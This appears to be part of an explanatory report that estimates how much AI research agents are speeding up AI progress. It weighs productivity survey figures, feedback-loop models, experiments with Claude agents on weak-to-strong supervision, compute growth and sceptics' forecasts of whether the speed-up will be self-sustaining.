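One estimate of a point's current value spreads the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%. At that rate, each round of improvement produces a further round about six tenths as large, so the effect fades. The 9% figure is probably too high, because staff may have overestimated their gains and labour is only one input to research.

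A weakness of this calculation is that it averages over more than a year. If the first eight points had made researchers only 1.5 times as productive and the next eight had brought the total to four times, each recent point would have been worth 13%, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has probably been rising. They also mention OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, though this measures OpenAI's use of AI rather than how much its research sped up.

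In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, and it provides little information about 2027.

### The case for a large speed-up

People who expect AI systems that do research to speed up progress greatly can accept most of these limits, because progress can become much faster for a while even if the feedback loop doesn't sustain itself. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, which assumes that computing power doesn't grow and that the strength of the feedback is 0.7, less than the 1 needed for a runaway loop. In the model, AI still makes 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year after it takes over all AI research.

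This is a good answer to the objection about duplication, and the simpler example above gives a similar result. A hundred times as many researchers are useful even if 90% of the extra effort is wasted. But the calculation assumes full automation, which Anthropic hasn't reached in any area it measured. If people still have to do one essential part of the work, such as choosing the experiments, that part may limit how fast the whole project can go.

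Anthropic replies that great insights are rare and most progress comes from routine work, in which researchers scale something up, find out what breaks and fix it. If AI does nearly all of that, people can spend their time choosing directions, and each person can direct far more work. Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what to do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be more useful for catching mistakes than for replacing good researchers.

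AI agents outperformed two human researchers in an Anthropic experiment on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The two people worked for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents that shared their findings closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. That is about ten times the hours of two people working a 40-hour week, but the agents worked in parallel and designed all their experiments themselves. The conditions suited them because they could measure their own progress, so nobody had to read every attempt. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

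Better models can also help relieve the shortage of computing power, because they bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in a fuller version of their model. The world's AI computing capacity is already growing about 3.3-fold a year. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, because people have to make the chips and build the data centres, and power shortages or local opposition can delay them.

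Sceptics expect these frictions to grow with the number of agents. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that more agents and more computing power bring more repetition and loss, and predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Experiments with large teams of agents give this forecast some support. Experts were also divided at a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. In a METR survey published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 8%.

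Cunningham and colleagues describe a middle possibility, in which progress comes in spurts. AI is likely to improve some parts of training sooner than others, especially those where a computer can quickly check the result. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making the same process a thousand times cheaper would still leave the total just over $50 million, until AI or people improve the other one.
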